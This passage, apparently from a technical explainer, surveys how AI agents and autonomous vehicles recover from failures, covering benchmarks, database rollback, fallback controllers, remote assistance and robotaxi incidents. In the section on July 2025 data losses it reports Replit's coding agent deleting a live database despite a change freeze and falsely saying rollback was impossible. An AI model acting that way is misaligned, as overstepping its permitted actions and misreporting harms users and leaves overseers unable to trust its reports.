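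The two thinking models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. This seems to conflict with the running-total experiment, but in that experiment the thinking models worked without referring to their earlier answers. In a conversation, a model has to separate what the user said from what it assumed, and the thinking models' replies were a third longer on average, which left more room for assumptions. Repeating all the user's earlier messages on every turn left GPT-4o's wrong answers in the conversation and raised its score only from 59 to 65, compared with 91 when it received the pieces together.

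Newer models have improved a little. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a retest by Laban's team in which the loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Thinking also helps more now. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), another test of long conversations, it added 7 to 14 points for each of five model families. The gains were smallest on items that required the model to hold back from acting, which is what a model needs to do when a task is only half explained.

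Correcting a model directly doesn't always work either. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes models that acknowledge a clarification and then answer based on the interpretation they should have dropped. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) measured what happens when a user questions a wrong answer. On answerable questions, GPT kept its wrong answer 72% to 73% of the time and Claude 57% to 59%, but in most conditions Claude was at least as likely to switch to a new wrong answer as to the right one.

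Training can reduce the problem. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding a model for holding back when it lacked information raised performance in such conversations from 62.6% to 75.1%. Laban's team recommends a simpler remedy for users, who can ask the model to summarise all the requests so far and then start a new conversation from the summary. This restart from a known state works only if the summary doesn't include the mistake.

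### When a tool becomes unavailable

An agent may also need a new route because something outside its control has broken. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 830 questions, with 4,450 functions they could call to look up answers. Every question had at least two routes to the answer with no functions in common. The test software disabled the first relevant function the agent tried and returned an explicit message that the function was unavailable and the agent should try another.

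| Model | Accuracy, all functions working | Accuracy, first route disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 64.1% | 35.3% |

In most failed runs, the agent never tried an alternative. In 53% to 66% of failed runs, the right function never appeared in the search results, often because the agent used poor search terms. In another 12% to 26%, the function appeared but the agent never used it. Finding the alternative was therefore harder than using it. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 only the three functions it needed, so it did not have to search, disabling one of them lowered its accuracy only slightly.

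Wang and colleagues also removed every working way to reach an answer, to see whether agents would stop. Llama 3.3 often gave up before it ran out of turns, but Qwen 2.5 generally kept going. Larger models answered more questions correctly than smaller ones but lost about as much accuracy when a function failed. The scores are a poor guide to current agents because all these models are now old and the study left out thinking models because of their cost.

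*Recovery-Bench* tests how well agents recover by starting them from the files and action history of an agent's failed run. GPT-5 did worse than other models on command-line tasks when starting fresh, but did much better when it had to recover from a failed run. Like the household tests that scored recovery and robustness separately, this result suggests that a ranking on ordinary tasks may not predict how well agents recover.

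### Longer tasks and the failure rate

The main evidence that agents have become better at recovery is that they can now complete longer software tasks. METR's comparison of failed runs also suggests improvement, since a later model adapted to its mistakes better than GPT-4 did. But according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to look for information themselves.

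Ord's constant-failure-rate model shows why longer tasks alone can't prove that recovery has improved. If h is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

success = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with h = 1 hour completes 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Now suppose that the agent makes a mistakes an hour and recovers from a share r of them. Only the rest are fatal, so

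h = ln 2 / (a(1 − r))

If an agent makes two mistakes an hour and recovers from half of them, h is about 42 minutes. Raising recovery to 75% doubles h to 83 minutes, but so does halving the number of mistakes, so h alone doesn't show which one changed. To find out, researchers have to read the runs or start agents from failed states.

The more flexible curve that led Ord to withdraw this model, as Zhao recounts, has the form

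success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ = 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton (2026) estimated κ at about 0.37 for humans and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. METR's original figures are consistent with the estimate for models. The tasks that the models it tested completed 80% of the time were 4 to 6 times shorter than those they completed half the time, which corresponds to κ between about 0.63 and 0.82. A constant failure rate would make them only 3.1 times shorter.

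Zhao's objection applies here too, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks could push κ below 1 even if people were no better than models at recovering from mistakes. In Mittal's artificial tasks, a constant failure rate per step fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held up until the task reached a certain length and then dropped sharply, which means the failure rate rose instead of declining.

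### Undoing a mistaken database change

Sometimes an agent can't repair a mistake by carrying on, however skilled it is. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested this by replaying part of an agent's run, applying a known correct solution from that point, and checking whether the task succeeded. The success rate ranged from 7.6% for a coding agent to 87.4% for telecom customer service. A fixed solution may fail where an agent could adapt, so the low figure probably understates how often recovery was possible. Still, where the known solution fails, the agent may need to undo something before it continues.

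Suppose an online shop asks an agent to delete 40 test accounts from its customer database. The agent writes the wrong condition, so its command also matches 4,000 real customers. The shop's options depend on when a person or program discovers the mistake.

A mistaken deletion is easiest to stop before the command runs. The agent can count the rows that match the deletion's condition and stop if it finds 4,040 when it expected 40. A program outside the agent can also block any unapproved deletion of more than 100 rows. This limit will block some legitimate work too, but it doesn't depend on the agent remembering an instruction.

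If the command has run, the agent may still be able to *roll back* the change. Databases can group commands into a *transaction*, whose effects stay provisional until the program commits them. Before the database changes a row, it records the change in a log. If an agent deletes some customer rows, counts the customers that remain before committing, and finds too few, it can cancel the transaction, and the database will use the log to restore every deleted row.

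Once the agent has committed the transaction, the shop needs a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of an earlier state. Say the database made a copy at 9:00, the agent deleted the accounts at 10:00, and someone noticed at noon. The shop can load the copy and replay the log up to 9:59 to recover the database as it was just before the mistake. But switching the whole shop back to that state would lose two hours of new orders. A better option is to restore the old version alongside the live one and copy over only the missing customer accounts, though orders placed since then may conflict with the restored data.

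Neither method can undo what has already left the database. If the shop's software automatically refunded the deleted customers' gift-card balances and emailed them that their accounts had closed, the shop needs *compensating actions*, such as reversing the refunds and sending a correction. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to organise these, which they called a *saga*. Each step Tᵢ comes with an action Cᵢ that offsets it. If the third step fails, the program runs

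T₁, T₂, T₃ (fails), C₂, C₁

working backwards through the steps that succeeded. The offset is rarely perfect, because some customers will have read the first email and gone elsewhere. A compensating action can also fail, for instance if a customer has already spent the refund.

A designer can make some irreversible actions reversible by delaying them. A database can mark accounts as deleted and erase them only after 30 days, and an email program can hold messages for ten minutes. For an action with no undo and no useful delay, such as sending money to a stranger, the designer can only limit what the agent can do alone.

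### Was the action carried out?

Before an agent retries or undoes an action, it has to determine whether the action happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that renews a subscription for $1,200. The payment service takes the money, but the connection drops before its reply arrives. The agent receives an error, tries again and charges the customer twice.

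Their test runs each task once normally and once with a fault, and scores recovery only on tasks that the agent completed in the normal run. In the main tests, the fault was a lost reply after the action had gone through. With a rule that resends a failed request up to three times, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of normal runs but recovered in 21% of the tasks scored for recovery. It produced duplicate actions in 66% of all its trials with a fault. GLM-5.2 recovered at a similar rate and produced duplicates in 51% of its trials with a fault. These results reflect the retry rule more than the models' judgement, because the software around the model resends the request.

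One remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that stays the same when the agent repeats a request. If the server has already handled a request with that key, it returns the earlier result instead of acting again. Only 3 of the 12 test tasks used services that recognised the keys, so adding them raised the two models' recovery rate only from 21% to 33%. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise the keys, the rate rose to 97%. But their keys depend on the content of the request, so two intended payments of the same amount to the same person within one task would count as one.

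An agent can also check the state of the service before retrying. Sah and colleagues compared these methods on four tasks, varying where in the action the fault occurred.

| Method | Fault before any change | Fault partway through | Reply lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend the request | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Resend with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then resend if necessary | 77% | 26% | 75% |

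If a fault occurs before an action has had any effect, a retry is harmless and all three methods do equally well. Faults partway through an action are much harder to recover from. Checking worked in one of the four tasks, a cloud deployment, where it showed that the new service was already running. In a database task, the fault left a table half created, and the agent checked a catalogue that did not match the table. Seeing the damage also helps only if the agent can repair it. In a third task, an abandoned lock file blocked further changes to a code repository, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it.

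The services were simulated, and with only 12 test tasks, the averages could change a lot if different tasks were selected. Sah and colleagues also left checkpoints and compensating actions out of the comparison, because many outside services don't allow a saved copy and nobody had defined how to reverse each action. The results support keys and checks, but don't measure how well agents roll back a change or compensate for it.

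### Two data losses in July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, although he had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent wrote that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

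The freeze was an instruction in the conversation, and nothing in the system enforced it. Recovery was possible because an earlier state of the database had survived the deletion, and because Lemkin checked the agent's claim instead of accepting it. If the agent could also have deleted the saved state, one mistake could have destroyed both. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent could make mistakes on a copy.

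In the same month, a product manager asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move his files into a new folder. In his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded. When Windows moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist, it can give the file the folder's name instead. Each file therefore overwrote the one before it, and he reported that only the last survived. The moves produced no error messages because each had technically succeeded. Checking that the new folder existed would have prevented the loss, and a copy of the files outside the agent's reach would have let him recover them.

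## Safe stops, backup controllers and human help

An agent that can't resume its task by itself can stop, hand control to a simpler program or ask a person for help. Many systems do all three in turn.

### Stopping or carrying on

After a serious failure, a *fail-safe* system enters a state in which it can do little harm, usually by stopping. A *fail-operational* system keeps its essential functions running, perhaps at reduced capability, because stopping would be dangerous.

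A spacecraft enters a fail-safe state called safe mode if a reading is far out of range or no command arrives for too long. It switches off its scientific instruments, turns its solar panels towards the sun and waits for instructions. Engineers may need a few hours to several weeks to return it to normal operation. An airliner with a failed engine can't wait in the air, so it has to fly to an airport on the remaining engine.

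The two designs overlap. A spacecraft in safe mode still has to control its orientation, temperature and radio. In 2006, Mars Global Surveyor entered safe mode at the wrong angle to the sun, which overheated its batteries and ended the mission. Engineers may disable safe mode while a spacecraft enters orbit around a planet, because a pause then could lose the whole mission. The airliner has to keep flying only until it can land. A driverless car is in between, since it can stop almost anywhere but may have to drive a little further to stop safely.

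### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s, pairs a capable but unverified main controller with a *backup controller* simple enough to verify. A decision module chooses which one controls the machine.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) sets out the conditions under which a backup controller can keep a system safe. A state is *admissible* if it meets every safety limit, and *recoverable* if the backup controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, one metre from a wall, is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable. At every step, the decision module predicts the effect of the main controller's next command. If the command could lead to an unrecoverable state, the backup controller takes over while the system is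 still in a recoverable one.

Suppose the backup controller can only brake in a straight line, at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 7.5 metres during the delay and 22.5 metres while braking, so the backup controller must take over at least 30 metres before the obstacle. At any speed v, a state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least 0.5v + v²/10 metres away.

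The decision module must also allow for the time between its checks. Suppose it checks every tenth of a second, and the main controller can accelerate the car at 3 metres per second squared. Before the next check, the car could travel 1.5 metres and reach 15.3 metres per second. It would then need another 31.1 metres to stop, so the module should switch at about 32.6 metres. A common shortcut is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change.

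As with the earlier car on ice, the guarantee depends on the assumed braking. If a wet road limited braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car would need 45 metres to stop, so switching at 30 metres would leave it hitting the obstacle at about 9.5 metres per second. Designers could always assume a wet road, but the backup controller would then interrupt 15 metres too early on dry roads. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that quick switching rules become too cautious when the calculations behind them are restrictive. As its title indicates, the paper proposes constructing the safe region while the system runs, to suit the current context.

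Other versions also move work from design time to run time. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes every position a vehicle could reach within a short period. The backup controller takes over if any of these overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to prove the backup controller safe in advance. In designs of this kind, software checks a sequence of commands before the machine relies on it. If a check fails or takes too long, the machine follows the last sequence that passed, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, the design provably prevented collisions even though its neural networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

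*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If both controllers run on the same computer, one crash can disable them both. If the decision module depends on a camera that has missed an obstacle, it gets no signal to switch to the backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the architecture to perception, where learned and safety components can cooperate. It favours components that use different algorithms or sensors, because copies of the same component tend to share its design faults.

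### Keeping options open during a slow decision

A switching rule works well for distances and speeds, but some dangers depend on what an object is. A keyboard on the ground doesn't matter to a drone that is about to land, but another drone on its landing pad does. A large language model can often tell the difference, but by the time the model answers, the drone may have flown too far to turn away.

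Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, presented a system called AESOP that deals with this delay in three steps:

1. A small language model converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with lists from earlier, uneventful operation. If it finds nothing similar, it raises an alarm. On the drone's own type of computer, describing and converting a scene took about a twentieth of a second.
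2. The alarm triggers a larger language model, which decides whether to carry on or use one of several fallbacks, such as landing in a field.
3. Until the answer arrives, a planner keeps the fallbacks available.

For the third step, the planner computes a route to the goal and a route to each fallback site. All the fallback routes must be identical for the first K time steps, where K is the longest the larger model should take to answer. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared part, generally slowing down. If the answer arrives within K steps, the drone can still take any of the fallback routes. If at least one fallback was also possible at the start, a theorem guarantees that the drone will reach the chosen site within a fixed time.

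In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the site the language model chose. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of them, and one that planned a fallback only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

These results show that the drone could carry out a decision, not that the decision was right. In separate tests on written descriptions of flights, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones when it reasoned step by step. But it took an average of 18.9 seconds in the hardware tests, while the simulation had allowed only 1.5 seconds. GPT-3.5, which Sinha and colleagues used on a real drone, took 3.1 seconds but was less accurate, choosing a fallback for 82% of the dangerous anomalies and 28% of the harmless ones. At the simulated drone's average speed of about 2.5 metres per second, it would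 fly 8 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 and 47 metres for GPT-4. These models are old and the figures are out of date, but any slower model still needs a longer shared route, which may leave fewer fallbacks within reach.

A false alarm causes little disruption in this design, because the drone usually just slows down until the larger model dismisses the alarm. False alarms could still be too frequent, though. In a driving simulator, a version that compared camera images directly flagged 5% of ordinary scenes, but this rose to 57% when its stored images came only from other routes.

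### The minimal risk condition

SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers, calls the safe state for a driverless car the *minimal risk condition* in its standard J3016. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) restates the definition as the condition to which a person or an automated driving system may bring a vehicle to reduce crash risk when a trip can't or shouldn't be completed.

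The standard's levels of automation depend on who has to reach that condition. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, which reproduces part of the standard, explains that a level 3 car may be able to pull over by itself where there is a clear shoulder but can't guarantee a safe stop in every case. At level 4, the car must reach the condition without a person's help.

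European Union law is more specific. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles, and its original text (the current version dates from March 2026) defines the condition as a stable and stopped state. A vehicle must enter this state when it reaches the limits of its operational design domain or when a failure prevents it from driving. It must stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road, and should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared unless the failure is severe. It may leave this state only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. Braking from 30 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared takes 7.5 seconds and about 112 metres, so the brakes, the steering and some of the sensors must keep working for at least that long after the failure.

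The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted a global regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries that are party to the underlying agreement. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027. Once in force, it will require manufacturers to have audited safety management and to monitor their vehicles continuously (UN News, 2026).

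The documents around the UN regulation leave open what a "mitigated risk condition" looks like. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance in which the car is fully stopped with its parking brake on, and could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting rules, notes that the text did not require manufacturers to report a car that reached the condition but stopped in an unsafe place. If that is still the case, official figures on failed stops will leave out some of the most dangerous ones.

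An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) found a circularity in J3016. The standard lets the minimal risk condition vary with the type of system failure. If the condition is the best a damaged system can do, every system that can stop will reach it, and the difference between levels 3 and 4 disappears. The essay proposes separating the *attainable* condition, the best the damaged system can manage, from the *expected* one, the best a working system could manage in the same car on the same road.

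| Event | Attainable condition | Expected condition |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stopped in lane | Stopped in lane |
| A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable | Stopped in lane | Stopped in lane |
| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | Stopped in lane | Stopped on the shoulder |

In the third case the driving system has failed, even if stopping in the lane was the right decision by then. The distinction stops a manufacturer from lowering the standard by fitting fewer spare sensors. The essay acknowledges that it can be hard to apply in practice, because engineers can't always say whether a part such as a brake actuator belongs to the driving system or to the rest of the car.

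### When stopping is dangerous

All these rules are based on the assumption that a stopped vehicle is safer than a moving one. This is usually true on a quiet street, but not on a railway crossing, in a burning tunnel or across the exit of a fire station. Moving to a better place can also be a mistake, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision in 2023.

Whether a car with a damaged sensor should stop in its motorway lane or drive to the shoulder may depend on how long it will be stationary. Suppose a stopped car has a 1 in 10,000 chance per minute of being hit in the lane, and driving to the shoulder takes half a minute at ten times that risk. With these invented figures, driving to the shoulder carries a 0.05% chance of a crash. Stopping in the lane carries a 0.2% chance if the car stays for 20 minutes, but only 0.02% if somebody clears it within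 two. A company that answers calls for help slowly should therefore have its cars take more risk to get out of the way.

The number of stopped vehicles also matters. Traffic can get round one stationary car, but 50 can keep ambulances out of a district, even if each car has followed its own rules correctly.

Stopping can also cause problems for other agents. A two-legged robot falls over if its motors lose power, and a robot arm may drop what it is holding on somebody. A software agent that halts midway can leave a lock file that blocks everyone else's work, as one did in tests by Sah and colleagues. The designer of each agent has to work out which state is safe at each stage of the task, and a single stop button may not put the agent in that state.

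### Remote assistance

A stopped agent may need only a piece of information to continue, such as whether it may cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry. In *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere answers such questions without continuously driving the vehicle.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how the largest American robotaxi company uses human help. Nobody watches a car throughout its trip. When it needs help, the car sends a specific request. A helper looks at the situation and gives advice, which the car's software can use or reject.

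Delay is one reason for leaving the driving to the car. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 for those abroad. If the reply takes as long as the request, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres during the round trip to a helper abroad, and further while the helper thinks. The car's ability to reject advice also gives some protection against a helper who misreads the scene, but only if the car's own sensors can detect the mistake.

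Remote helpers can sometimes also prompt a stopped car to move. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some of Waymo's American staff can prompt a car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, which the company said had happened only in training. Under the European rules, a remote operator may not drive the car, but after a safe stop may ask it to move itself to a better place nearby at up to 6 kilometres per hour.

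Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the vehicles send requests for help. Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies for that figure, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

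### When many vehicles ask at once

An invented request rate can still show how such a system behaves under stress. Suppose 2,500 cars are on the road, each asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes a minute. About 42 requests arrive every minute, and 70 helpers can answer 70, so

load = 42/70 = 60%

If the requests are independent, hardly any cars would have to wait. An average of 42 helpers would be busy at one time, and the number would usually stay between about 29 and 55.

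If a disturbance such as the blackout that darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025 made every car ask for help three times as often, requests would arrive at 125 a minute while the helpers still answered 70. The backlog would grow by 55 a minute at first, then more slowly, because a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again. After ten minutes, about 400 cars would be waiting. If the disturbance continued, the number of cars waiting or getting an answer would level off at about 1,100, or 44% of those on the road, and each request would take nearly 16 minutes. Once the cars went back to asking once an hour, the helpers would need almost half an hour to clear the queue.

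A staffing level with 40% to spare on an ordinary day can therefore fail within minutes when one cause affects the whole fleet. To keep the load at 60% during the surge, the company would need about 210 helpers, most of whom would have nothing to do on other days. Reducing the number of questions is cheaper. If 20 cars send questions about the same junction with dead traffic lights, one answer could serve them all, and a car that could treat a dead light as a stop sign might not need help. The company could also give priority to cars blocking a junction or a fire engine. Remote help depends on a working mobile network, so each car also needs a safe default in case no answer comes.

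### Asking bystanders

Someone standing next to a robot can help in ways a remote helper can't, such as pressing a lift button or picking up a fallen parcel. Manuela Veloso's group at Carnegie Mellon University built this kind of help into the CoBots, wheeled robots that carried things and guided visitors around university buildings. The robots had no arms, so to change floors they went to the lift and asked a person nearby to press the button. The researchers called this *symbiotic autonomy*, because the robots did jobs for people and people did the few things the robots couldn't do for themselves.

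A robot can plan around such help by estimating how long asking will take and how likely it is to work. If someone passes the lift every four minutes on average, and half of those people agree to help, the robot should expect to wait eight minutes. If the people in an office two minutes away nearly always agree, it will save time by fetching one of them. But they may get tired of being interrupted, so the robot should weigh each interruption against the time saved and spread its requests among several offices.

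Bystanders are untrained, have no obligation to help the robot and may mislead it for fun. A robot can guard against this by checking the result, for example by confirming that the lift has reached the right floor before rolling out. It should also limit which actions it takes on a stranger's word. Pressing the wrong lift button delays the robot by a few minutes, but a car could hit a delivery robot if a passer-by wrongly tells it that a road is clear.

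## What robotaxi failures have shown

Robotaxis are driverless cars that carry paying passengers. They use most of the recovery methods described so far, including software that detects trouble, safe stops and remote helpers. Companies have to explain some failures to regulators, so the public record often covers how the company responded and fixed the problem as well as the failure.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

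On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. Then, as Fortune (2024) recounts, it began to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company had dealt with regulators. Exponent found that before the first collision, the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Its decisive mistake, after it hit her, was to classify the impact as a side-on collision, which led it to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency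 stop. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software chose to pull over because it failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's own position.

The car had therefore detected the collision but misdiagnosed it. Pulling over is a sensible response to a side-on collision with another vehicle, because it clears the lane. It's a terrible response if someone is under the car. When the diagnosis is uncertain, the car needs an action that is acceptable under every likely cause. Let q be the probability that a person is under or against the car. Moving is better only if

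q × harm of dragging someone < harm of waiting for a check

Suppose dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane while a remote helper checks the camera images. The car should stay where it is unless the probability that moving would drag someone is below 1 in 10,000. An estimate that low isn't justified if the car was tracking a pedestrian moments before a collision and can no longer detect her.

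Cruise then made a second mistake when it reported the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it found that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash, as Cruise acknowledges in its statement on the two reports. Fortune reports that in early communication with some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Because that account leaves out the failed recovery, anyone relying on it would think the robotaxi had responded correctly and would not know that its pull-over routine needed repair.

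In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives, laid off 24% of its staff and said it was "profoundly remorseful", according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

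The two reports are unusually detailed, and Koopman (2024) based an analysis of the crash on them. However, the published technical report is redacted, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) describes the Quinn Emanuel report as much more informative about Cruise than about its owner, General Motors. He points out that both companies were Quinn Emanuel's clients and that the report omits General Motors' internal discussions.

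### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they could also ask a remote helper to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, requests for confirmation spiked, creating a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

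The number of signals alone doesn't explain the backlog. Spread evenly over eight hours, 7,000 crossings would be about 15 a minute. Even if every crossing required a one-minute check, only about 15 helpers would have been busy at a time, and Waymo reported about 70 on duty nationwide two months later. So the requests probably came in bursts, took longer to answer than usual, or included many from cars stuck in traffic. The 7,000 also leaves out cars that never got through.

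According to later figures from a city hearing and Fast Company's review of documents, robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times during the disruption, and people had to move about 60 cars by hand. Those stops total at least 53 hours, not counting delays to anyone stuck behind the cars. Some robotaxis also blocked each other. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith observed that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. A helper who sees one car's request at a time may not know which cars to move first.

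Waymo suspended the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its fix was to send the whole fleet information about power cuts, so that each car could cross junctions without working traffic lights "more decisively". It also promised better emergency planning and more training for emergency crews.

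The earlier queue calculation suggests that removing unnecessary questions is cheaper than hiring enough helpers for the worst day, but doing so also removes a safeguard. If checks prevent a bad decision at one dark junction in 5,000, then 7,000 crossings without them would include one or two bad decisions. Whether clearer roads justify that risk depends on what the checks had been catching, which Waymo hasn't disclosed.

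The repair also applies only to power cuts. An earthquake or a large street event could produce a surge of different questions. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists traffic disruptions during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks among Waymo's difficulties in the city. A default for any unanswered question, such as parking in the nearest legal space after a minute, would cover those surges too.

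### The Wuhan stoppage

In 2026, a system malfunction in Wuhan stopped at least 100 robotaxis belonging to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. Unlike the San Francisco failure, which began with a fault in the city's power supply, this one began in the system that the cars depended on, so they could all fail even when nothing was wrong on the roads.

The term "system malfunction" is too vague to show which repair is needed. If a central server fails, each car needs enough software on board to park by itself. If the mobile network fails, a second network may help. If the cause is a faulty software update, both precautions may be useless, and the company should test updates on a few cars first. Adding spare sensors to each car would not help in any of these cases.

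The average number of stops per car would also hide the problem of many cars stopping at once. If 100 cars each stopped once a year at random times, a city would have about two stopped cars a week, which one recovery crew could probably handle. If all 100 stopped together, the yearly total would be the same, but most of the cars would have to wait for a crew while traffic built up around them.

### Closed freeway lanes

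Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes during 2026, after several attempted repairs. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, describes the first part of this history. It covers 3,871 vehicles, all with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. News reports on a second notice, 26E086, describe the rest.

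| Date in 2026 | Failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned work zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars learned of closures and responded to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, then issued a recall and updated the software |
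| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes | Waymo narrowed its operating limits on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more entries | California banned the cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November |

The June notice gives two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise the work zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second can happen even if the car has detected the cones. For example, if a lorry drifts towards the car, the lane beyond the cones looks like the safest place because it is empty, even though it is closed because people are working further along it.

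Passengers could do little about these failures. Elliot Slade was riding to San Francisco with his fiancée when their car sped through a work zone with the police behind it. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he says he thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood, and Waymo later gave him three free rides.

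The June repair improved the recognition of work zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made the car slow down when its software detected a possible work zone, and let remote helpers do more for a car that had entered one. Slowing down gives the car more time to recover. With the half-second reaction time and hard braking assumed in earlier examples, a car needs about 85 metres to stop from 29 metres per second (65 miles per hour), but only 26 metres from 15 metres per second. However, a false alarm leaves a slow car in fast traffic. Slowing down also can't help when the software classifies a closed lane as open, because the car then keeps its speed.

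According to the June notice, Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every affected car had the new software by 29 June. Passengers waited longer in some places. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported on 30 July that the cars would return to Bay Area freeways within days.

The entries into closed lanes that began in October involved both the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system, according to the second recall notice, cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo changed its operational design domain to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. They caused no collisions or injuries, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

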